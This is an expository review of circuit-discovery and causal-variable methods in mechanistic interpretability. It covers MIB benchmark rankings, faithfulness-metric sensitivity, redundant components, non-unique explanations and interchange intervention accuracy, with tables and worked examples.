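| Information flow routes | 1 forward | 1 forward |

The compute needed to learn a mask depends on how long the mask trains, typically hundreds or thousands of steps over the whole dataset. Memory can be a tighter limit. Mueller and colleagues could not run UGS on their larger models with an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, even with one example at a time. They also left out any method that took more than a week, so they ran exact patching only on GPT-2 small and Qwen.

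### The ranking in MIB

Mueller and colleagues tested every method on only a few combinations of model and task, including Qwen-2.5 0.5B on IOI. The first two columns of figures below give the scores for that combination. The last two average the published public-test scores over all eleven combinations, counting addition and subtraction as one task. A dash means the method did not run on every combination.

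| Method | CMD, Qwen on IOI | CPR, Qwen on IOI | Average CMD | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| EAP, learned replacement values | 0.16 | 0.70 | – | – |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Node attribution patching with IG | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
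| Node attribution patching | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.49 | 1.21 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Random scores | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

EAP-IG-inputs is the best method overall, as Mueller and colleagues conclude. Its advantage over plain EAP is mostly on CPR, where it finds circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly. Its average lead on CMD is tiny. EAP-IG-activations often does just as well as EAP-IG-inputs, but it did worse with Llama on ARC, where its CMD was 0.30 on the easy questions and 0.37 on the harder ones, compared with 0.11 and 0.22 for EAP-IG-inputs.

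Counterfactual ablation gave EAP a better CMD than mean ablation in all eleven combinations and a better CPR in nine. In one of the two exceptions, Qwen on IOI, EAP's CPR is slightly below that of random scores. Some of counterfactual ablation's overall advantage arises because *MIB* also uses it to evaluate every circuit, so the search and the test use the same replacement values.

Node-level methods in *MIB* select neurons, because whole components would be too large for the smallest circuits. Mueller and colleagues describe node-level circuits as weak on both scores, which they attribute to each neuron bringing in all of its outgoing connections, needed or not. On multiple choice, however, node attribution patching with IG had the highest CPR of any method for both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87).

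Exact patching scored best on both metrics for IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30. Its CMD for Qwen on the same task was 0.49, which is as hard to explain as its low AUROC on the network with a known circuit.

Most results on the private test set were similar to those on the public set. The clearest exception was CPR for Llama on the harder ARC questions. EAP-IG-inputs fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private one, and EAP fell from 0.82 to 0.26, close to the random score of 0.25. Their CMD scores hardly changed. The ranking on that task is therefore less reliable than the rest.

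### The 2025 competition

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Most entries improved on existing methods by combining their scores or choosing connections more carefully.

Philipp Mondorf's team combined methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses the EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for training a mask. Their hybrid ensemble averages the learned mask's scores with the three sets used in the parallel ensemble.

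Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they used them to build the circuit. Because a connection's score can be positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another, they recomputed the scores on many resampled versions of the training data and dropped connections whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with those whose scores were largest in magnitude. Finally, they used integer linear programming, an optimisation method that selects the connections together rather than adding them one at a time as a greedy search does.

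Nicolò Brunello's team scored complete paths from the input to the output. Patching a connection affects every path that passes through it, but their method isolates the effect of a single path.

| Method | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen, IOI | CMD: Qwen, multiple choice | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen, IOI | CPR: Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
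| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Better edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

The hybrid ensemble had the best CPR in all three cases, but the edge selection method had the lower CMD on IOI. The path method did well for GPT-2 on IOI, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24, but its CMD for Qwen was 0.57. Edge selection also had one bad result, a CMD of 0.45 for Llama on multiple choice, compared with 0.14 for the baseline.

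Some of the gains may be smaller than they look, because the competition scored its entries on the private test set, but the baseline figures in its tables are identical to those that Mueller and colleagues published for the public set. For IOI circuits found with EAP-IG-inputs, Mueller and colleagues reported private-set CPRs of 1.89 for GPT-2 and 1.73 for Qwen. Compared with those figures, better edge selection ties on GPT-2 and scores slightly lower on Qwen, while the hybrid ensemble still scores clearly higher on both.

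### Results from 2026

Several newer methods try to improve the gradient estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes. The corrected method beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six *MIB* settings, with Gemma on IOI as the main exception. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which changes the rules for passing gradients back through the network. Among the methods compared on Llama, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two.

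Methods that use more computation do not always score better. EAP-GP replaces the straight-line path in EAP-IG with one that adapts to the model, which takes more computation. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the area under the faithfulness curve on IOI for an ordinarily trained model was −0.97 with EAP-GP and 0.87 with EAP-IG.

To avoid starting a new search for every task, Khadka trained a single program to remove connections from GPT-2 small on twelve tasks, then applied it to seven new ones. The program starts from the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest and can remove up to 30, or all those leaving one component, before checking faithfulness again. Without further training, it found circuits for the new tasks with faithfulness between 0.83 and 1.00. Brief extra training reduced the circuits to 290–700 connections.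 A separate search for each task still finds smaller circuits with less computation.

The largest reported gain comes from MAttr, the method introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, it ranked first on the *MIB* leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr trains a single mask for all circuit sizes at once. Each training step picks a random number k and converts the current importance scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. With four components and k = 2, for example, every weight starts at 0.5. The step then adjusts the scores to improve the result at that size. After training, the scores form one ranking, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Older mask methods need a separate training run for each level of sparsity, which Arora and colleagues estimate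 takes about 50 times as much compute.

Circuits that match the network at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so MAttr's circuits, with a CPR of 5.6, must on average greatly exaggerate the model's preference for the correct answer. Their average CMD would be at least 4.6, because CMD counts any overshoot as distance from the model. The circuits overshoot because the training objective on *MIB* maximises the logit difference and has no penalty for exceeding the model's own value.

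Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner, with the component-level MAttr circuits that Arora and colleagues had released. JuntaLearner patches sets of components together to detect backups, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones as it identifies which components matter. Across twelve combinations of model and task, MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. But its average CMD was worse, at about 0.92 compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

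Overshoot does not account for all of MAttr's success. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues capped faithfulness at 1 and gave more weight to small circuits, MAttr still scored higher than JuntaLearner on these twelve combinations, because its faithfulness rose at smaller circuit sizes. Arora and colleagues also measured how often a circuit favored the correct answer by any margin, similarly giving more weight to small circuits. On that measure, MAttr was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component.

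JuntaLearner is also faster than exact patching on a large model. In tests limited to attention heads, training on Llama took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching each of the 1,024 heads separately took 97 minutes. On GPT-2 small and the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3, training took two to eight times as long as exact patching, which takes only seconds or minutes when there are few heads to test.

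## What circuit scores can get wrong

A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and the procedure researchers use to test it. If another reasonable procedure would give the same circuit a much lower score, the first score is weak evidence about the network.

### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. It then retested the best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found for IOI in GPT-2 small.

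Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the network's logit difference. To get that figure, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts containing three different names. They also specified the token positions at which each head belongs to the circuit. Miller and colleagues varied these choices:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
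|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages | Higher |
| Test only prompts that name the giver first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

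Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made the original analysts much less confident and might have led them to choose different connections. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so the most appropriate test ablates connections at those positions. That test gave a median score well over 100%.

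For other choices, no option is clearly correct, because the replacement value helps define the task. In the x-counting network compiled by Tracr, for example, patching the connection that carries token positions changes nothing, so a minimal circuit can omit it. Zeroing the connection erases the positions, so a circuit tested with zeros must include it. The ACDC paper's reference circuit included this connection, although the search methods in that paper used patching or approximated it. The methods were therefore penalized for correctly omitting the connection. ACDC already tested connections, and Miller and colleagues adapted the other two methods to score connections instead of whole components. With a reference circuit that suited patching, all three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

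*MIB* appeared a year later and standardizes most of these choices. It tests every circuit on the same prompt pairs, with the same counterfactual replacements and the same logit difference, and measures size in connections. Unlike the original IOI score, its formula also subtracts the result for the empty circuit. The circuit in the earlier example has a faithfulness of 0.75 in *MIB* but would score 2.5/4, or 0.625, with the IOI formula. A common procedure lets researchers compare methods fairly, but a circuit that scores well with *MIB*'s counterfactuals could still score badly with averages or zeros as the replacements.

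### Prompts with a weak response

Scores also vary between prompts when the procedure stays the same. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that the most extreme scores come from dividing by a very small number. Here the effect is how far the output moves between the counterfactual prompt and the original:

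| | Network's effect | Circuit's effect | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |

The circuit is wrong by 0.4 on both prompts, but the error is much larger as a percentage on the second prompt because the network barely responds to that prompt. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the method of averaging. Averaging the two percentages gives a faithfulness of 295%. Averaging the effects first gives 2.05 for both the network and the circuit, so the faithfulness is 100%.

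To test this account, Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task, so a poor score could not result from fitting a circuit to other prompts. The scores still varied greatly. On one prompt, the circuit's error was 20 times the network's whole effect. When the network responded more weakly to a prompt, the circuit's relative error tended to be larger but its absolute error smaller. This pattern held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks.

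Wu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the effects before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did. This stops a few weak responses from dominating the result, but it also lets opposite errors cancel, so in the example a circuit that is wrong on both prompts gets a perfect score. Dividing the average size of the error by the average effect would avoid both problems. Here it gives an error of 0.4/2.05, or about 20%.

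Division by small numbers explains only part of the variation. Wu and colleagues found that when a network responds more strongly to a prompt, most of the increase comes from connections that were already important. Minor connections contribute about the same amount either way, so they account for a larger share of weak responses, and a circuit of fixed size leaves out more of the effect. They call the variation largely benign, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain strong responses. But a researcher who wants to know why a network barely responds to certain prompts would still be missing part of the answer.

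### When the worse circuit scores higher

Scores that vary with the procedure could still rank circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. It compared circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit is normally expected to reproduce more of the behaviour.

They measured each circuit in two ways. Its faithfulness was the negative of the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the network's, averaged over 100 prompts. As a behavioural check, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network on 100 other prompts, even when that answer was wrong. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid end year. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one that does better on the behavioural check has the lower faithfulness.

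To see whether scoring alone could cause misranking, they first made circuits without a search method, by editing reference circuits for four language-model tasks (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and an acronym task) and ten InterpBench networks. They swapped some of each circuit's components, from just one up to 75% of them, for components outside the circuit. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the language-model tasks and 0.7–16.3% on the InterpBench networks.

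Zero ablation was often far worse. On Greater-Than, it raised the share of misranked pairs from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often on average. For one InterpBench network, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one, with an average loss of 61.3 points.

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. One of the methods was a version of subnetwork probing that selects connections. These are the results for the four language-model tasks:

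| Search method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss in those pairs | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With values from other prompts, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, only slightly more than logit difference (16.4%) and probability difference (17.6%).

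The losses in the third column are small. With 100 test prompts, each prompt is worth one point, and Geng and colleagues counted every pair with any measurable difference, so some of the misrankings may come from chance variation in the measure used to check the rankings. But among the edited circuits for the language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had a loss of at least five points, even when the ablation used values from other prompts. Still, when a search returns several similar circuits, choosing by faithfulness would usually lead to only a small loss under this kind of ablation.

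The yardstick also doesn't show how a circuit behaves inside the intact network. Running a circuit by itself requires putting some value on the connections outside it, and the yardstick too uses activations from other prompts. In the first column of results, both measurements use the same kind of ablation but different prompts, and they count different things. Suppose the network gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%. A circuit that gives 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but favors a different answer, while a circuit that gives 90% and 10% favors the network's answer but has a divergence of 0.49. Which circuit is worse depends on whether one wants to explain the answer or the probabilities.

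The two measurements also use different replacement values in the columns for averages and zeros, so some of the extra misranking there may come from the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues had already found.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues trace many of the misrankings to what they call context distortion, in which replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to components inside it. For example, suppose a component in the circuit multiplies a signal from another circuit component by t, a signal from outside the circuit. If t is 1 on a given prompt in the intact network and ablation changes it to 0.2, the component passes on only a fifth of the signal, although nobody has altered the circuit. A rival circuit that doesn't depend on t could score higher for that reason alone.

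To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point on the yardstick. Fifty of the pairs involved values from other prompts, 25 involved averages and 25 involved zeros. For each pair, they restored the intact network's signals on some of the excluded connections, without changing either circuit. They grouped these connections by the component that receives them and tried random selections of 80%, 40%, 20%, 10% or 5% of the groups, with up to ten attempts per pair at each percentage. A selection succeeded if it corrected the ranking on the first set of prompts and then on the second.

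At least one selection succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that used values from other prompts. Natural activations can therefore still be wrong for the prompt they are used on. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically 17 connections into a single component.

This is good evidence that the context affects the ranking. It is weaker evidence that distortion explains misrankings in general, because each case allowed up to 50 attempts and needed only one to succeed. The 96% figure would be more informative if we also knew how often the same search overturns correct rankings.

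It is also debatable whether low scores caused by missing context are mistakes. If a circuit works only when it receives t, whatever supplies t arguably belongs in the circuit. Geng and colleagues suggest future methods should represent such dependencies explicitly and test whether their sources belong in the circuit. They don't propose restoration as a new score, because the restored signals may supply information the circuit could not compute itself.

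### Circuits that change with the sample

A circuit search uses a sample of prompts, and a different sample may give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation with bootstrap resampling, a standard way to estimate uncertainty from a single dataset. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement.

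The average overlap between circuits from resampled datasets was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share 72% of their connections. The overlap was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799). These averages don't cover the same tasks, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. This may explain why new prompts unexpectedly gave more consistent circuits than resampled old ones. They tentatively suggest an average bootstrap overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

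They also patched connections exactly in GPT-2 small and compared the effects across individual prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. This variation need not make the average unreliable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. But a search also needs a cut-off, and many connections may have averages so close to it that small errors determine which ones enter the circuit. Overlap counts all connections equally, so a circuit would still look unstable if the connections near the cut-off changed while those well above it stayed the same.

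Changing the search settings sometimes had a larger effect. On Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues changed both the replacement values and the way EAP-IG combined its scores. The two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections, which shared only three. Both circuits had an error rate of about 20%, so neither was obviously the better choice.

On IOI, two circuits from different settings shared only one connection. This result is less informative, because all the IOI circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the network on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that fit this badly can easily differ, so the result does not show whether circuits that fit well would differ too.

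Wu and colleagues reduced the variation between samples by changing how EAP-IG estimates a connection's importance. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the connection's activation by the average gradient over several steps. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results.

Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first of two steps and by 1 in the second. The gradient is 2 during the first step and 0 during the second, so the output rises by 8. EAP-IG estimates 5 × (2 + 0)/2 = 5, while CEAP gets the correct answer, 4 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 8.

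Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on four models with up to 2.8 billion weights. For each task, they searched for circuits using four samples of 1,000 prompts, treating different sentence templates separately because these often produce different circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, but they were not consistently more faithful. A useless method can also be stable, since one that always returned the same connections would have perfect overlap on every task.

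### Overlap that comes from ties

High overlap can also be an artifact of how a program sorts its results. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero.

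How a program breaks ties can affect whether two models appear to use the same attention heads. For each circuit, Sheng and Fu listed the ten heads with the most routing connections. On prompts that both models got right, the two models' lists had an average overlap of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the program chose among them in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, though the circuits and scores had not changed.

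In an extreme case, all 1,024 heads in each model would have the same score. Breaking ties by numerical order would then select the same ten heads from both models, for an overlap of 1. Two random selections of ten would have an average overlap of about 0.005.

Sheng and Fu also compared groups of similar connections and found an overlap of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from random selection weighted by the groups' scores. When they repeated the search on one model, the overlap was much higher, at 0.78–0.80, but so was the random baseline, at 0.75–0.77. An overlap therefore needs a baseline that matches how the researchers made the selection.

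Some coarser findings were more reliable. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by average circuit size, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented the attention heads differently. Circuits can therefore have a consistent size even when their parts differ.

### Redundant components

Single ablations can miss an essential part of the mechanism when another component can do the same job. Suppose the output is 1 if either component A or component B is on:

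| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either of two components is enough for the network to do a task, ablating just one changes nothing, so each gets an importance score of 0. A circuit built from these scores would leave out both and fail completely.

The search methods give different results in this case. If we write the output as A + B − AB, its gradient with respect to A is 1 − B, which is 0 when B is on, so EAP also gives both components a score of 0. EAP-IG-inputs turns both components on gradually. If they rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient falls from 1 to 0, and each component gets a score of 0.5. ACDC removes whichever component it tests first, because the output doesn't change, and keeps the other, which is then essential. The circuit therefore depends on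 the order of testing.

When two components are backups for each other, a circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises this result to circuits made of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every connection into the AND and ADDER gates, but only one connection into each OR gate. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore tend to discard backups.

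Restoring components one at a time, starting from the counterfactual run, has the opposite weakness, in that it reveals both inputs to an OR gate but misses the inputs to an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that neither direction alone can recover all the connections into both kinds of gate. Patching sets of components together, as JuntaLearner does, can also find backups, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially.

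### Several explanations that pass

When a network has redundant components, two different circuits can both be perfectly faithful. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common this is in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and kept the networks small enough to check every circuit.

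One can compute XOR in several ways. One method checks that at least one input is on and that both are not. Another checks whether only the first is on or only the second is on:

| First input | Second input | At least one on | Both on | Only first on | Only second on | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

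The methods always give the same output but use different intermediate values. A causal explanation is supposed to identify which values the network computes, and where.

The first network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues tried deleting every possible set of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

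They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for their intermediate values. Using interchange interventions, they found 159 placements of these values with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. The ambiguity therefore also affects tests that intervene on a network's internal values.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues checked only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

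These numbers overstate how much the explanations disagree, because the circuits did not have to be minimal and two of them may differ only by a connection that has no effect. The task was also extremely simple. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a network can compute it in many ways. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but some ambiguity remained. Language models do many more than four tasks, but they also have far more parts, and the experiments cannot show which difference matters more.

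### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that having several valid explanations is not a problem. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motions in terms of different quantities. If an explanation is meant to help predict or control a network, any explanation that does so reliably may be good enough.

Whether a circuit is good enough depends on its intended use. In the OR example, a circuit containing only A predicts the network's normal answers as well as one containing only B. But someone who tries to remove the behaviour by ablating only A will fail, because B still produces it. The two circuits pass the same test but lead to different predictions about ablating A, which the test did not include. Ablating A and B together would show that both circuits are incomplete.

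Further experiments can eliminate some of the competing explanations. If two explanations agree about every possible intervention, choosing between them makes no difference to prediction or control. Researchers can still find useful explanations when many are valid, but a perfect score doesn't establish that a circuit is *the* mechanism. It supports the narrower claim that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour under the interventions tested.

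Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because a rival may be only one component larger. They suggest stricter tests that account for every part of the network, including causal reasons for leaving parts out. They also suggest checking each explanation against several independent criteria.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way without having to describe how either one works, so the test doesn't require a unique explanation. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged, and then compare internal activations. If the networks share a mechanism, a variant of one should be no closer to its original than to the other network. A score of 1 means that the networks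 are indistinguishable by this comparison.

They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task and trained 100 networks to follow each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high with one another. The four algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two based on counting. On IOI, the average scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between the families. This matches earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

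The method still depends on circuit discovery, because Sun and Toneva need a circuit to decide which components they can safely alter. If the circuit omits a backup component, some of their variants may not share the original mechanism.

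## How claims about a single causal variable are tested

Circuit scores don't show what each component represents. To test whether an activation encodes a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition, researchers use interchange interventions, which replace the activation's value with the value it takes on another input.

### Swapping the carry between two sums

This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. Researchers write the proposed algorithm as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and match these variables with locations in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on a variable has the same effect on the algorithm's output as the matching intervention has on the network's output.

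For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues propose the method that children learn at school. The carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. In their example, the original input (the base) is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47:

| Run of the algorithm | Carry | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 1 | 42 |
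| 30 + 47 | 0 | 77 |
| 17 + 25, with the carry from 30 + 47 | 0 | 32 |

The experimenter then runs the network on 17 + 25 and replaces the activation that supposedly holds the carry with its value from 30 + 47. An answer of 32 would support the claim. An answer of 42 would mean the replacement had no effect, and 77 would mean it brought in the whole second sum instead of just the carry.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests that the explanation passes:

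IIA = (1/n) Σ [A(b, X ← X(c)) = N(b, Π ← Π(c))]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base input b and a counterfactual input c. A is the algorithm, N is the network, X is the variable and Π is the part of the activation that is supposed to carry it. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match after the swap and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues leave out inputs that the model gets wrong even without an intervention.

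The meaning of an IIA depends on which pairs are used. In *MIB*, half of the counterfactuals for addition are random sums, which have the same carry as the base about half the time. The other half of the counterfactuals always have a different carry from the base. For example, swapping the carry from 11 + 71 into 17 + 75 should lower the answer from 92 to 82. An intervention that did nothing would give the correct answer for about half of the random pairs and none of the others, so its IIA would be about 25%.

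### Choosing what to swap

An activation vector usually holds several kinds of information, and a variable may be spread over many of its neurons. Suppose a network stores one variable as the sum of two neurons and another as their difference. On the base input, the neurons are (4, 2), with a sum of 6 and a difference of 2. On the counterfactual input, they are (3, 7), with a sum of 10 and a difference of −4. Replacing one or both base values with the counterfactual ones changes both variables. To change only the sum to 10, one has to set the neurons to (6, 4), which keeps the difference at 2.

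A featurizer makes this possible. Here, its new coordinates would be the sum and the difference. The experimenter swaps the chosen coordinates and converts the result back into an ordinary activation. *MIB* compares five ways to do this:

| Method | Coordinates | How it chooses which coordinates to swap |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | The original neurons | It swaps all of them |
| Masked neurons | The original neurons | It learns a mask, using the algorithm's answers |
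| Principal components | The directions in which the activations vary most | The same |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Many features, of which only a few are active at once | The same |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Directions learned from the algorithm's answers | It swaps the directions it has learned |

DAS starts with random perpendicular directions and uses gradient descent to adjust them until swapping activations along them gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Methods based on principal components or SAEs construct their coordinates without information about the algorithm, then use its predicted outputs only to select among those coordinates.

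DAS therefore has an advantage, and Mueller and colleagues say its lead is unsurprising. They treat its score as a target for methods that build their coordinates without supervision. The comparison between SAE features and masked neurons is fairer, because both use the same supervised procedure to select coordinates.

### Facts about cities and rules of grammar

Two benchmarks from 2024 focus on this kind of test. RAVEL, by Jing Huang and colleagues, measures whether a method can change one fact about something without changing others. *MIB* uses RAVEL's questions about a city's country, continent and language.

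Suppose the base city is Paris and the counterfactual city is Tokyo. After swapping only the continent, the model should continue "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia", but the model should still name France as the country. RAVEL scores these requirements separately, with a "cause" score for whether the target attribute changes and an "isolation" score for whether the others stay the same. Huang and colleagues also developed MDAS, a version of DAS that trains for both requirements at once, which scored best in their tests on Llama 2 7B.

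In *MIB*'s version, half of the base prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score about 50%, and so would one that replaced everything about the city. The counterfactual prompt is either about a different attribute or is a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city. The counterfactual run shouldn't output the target attribute, so a method can't succeed just by copying a finished answer.

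Arora, Jurafsky and Potts built CausalGym to test methods on grammar, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. A typical agreement task pairs "The key next to the counter", which calls for "is", with "The keys next to the counter", which calls for "are". Many other words could follow, so CausalGym measures how far the intervention shifts the odds between two continuations. Suppose "is" is eight times as probable as "are" before the intervention, and "are" is four times as probable as "is" afterwards. The odds have changed by a factor of 32, so the score is the natural logarithm of 32, about 3.5.

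In CausalGym, DAS had larger effects than the other methods, including directions taken from linear probes. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts also used DAS to follow Pythia-1B through training on two harder rules, one of which allows "any" in "nobody has any" but not in "somebody has any". The mechanisms for both rules appeared in distinct stages rather than gradually. The benchmark includes a control for methods that can memorise arbitrary associations, and later results have made this control more important.

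### Which methods isolate a variable best

*MIB* also tests variables in multiple-choice questions. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base input, lettered D, and second in the counterfactual input, lettered M. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer B, the letter of the second option in the base. Swapping in the counterfactual's letter should make it answer M.

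These are the IIA scores for Llama-3.1 8B, in percent. They are averages over all layers, so the best layers score higher:

| Method | Position of the answer | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| Masked neurons | 66 | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Masked SAE features | 58 | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| Masked principal components | 53 | 62 | 48 | 53 | 37 |
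| Full vector | 46 | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |

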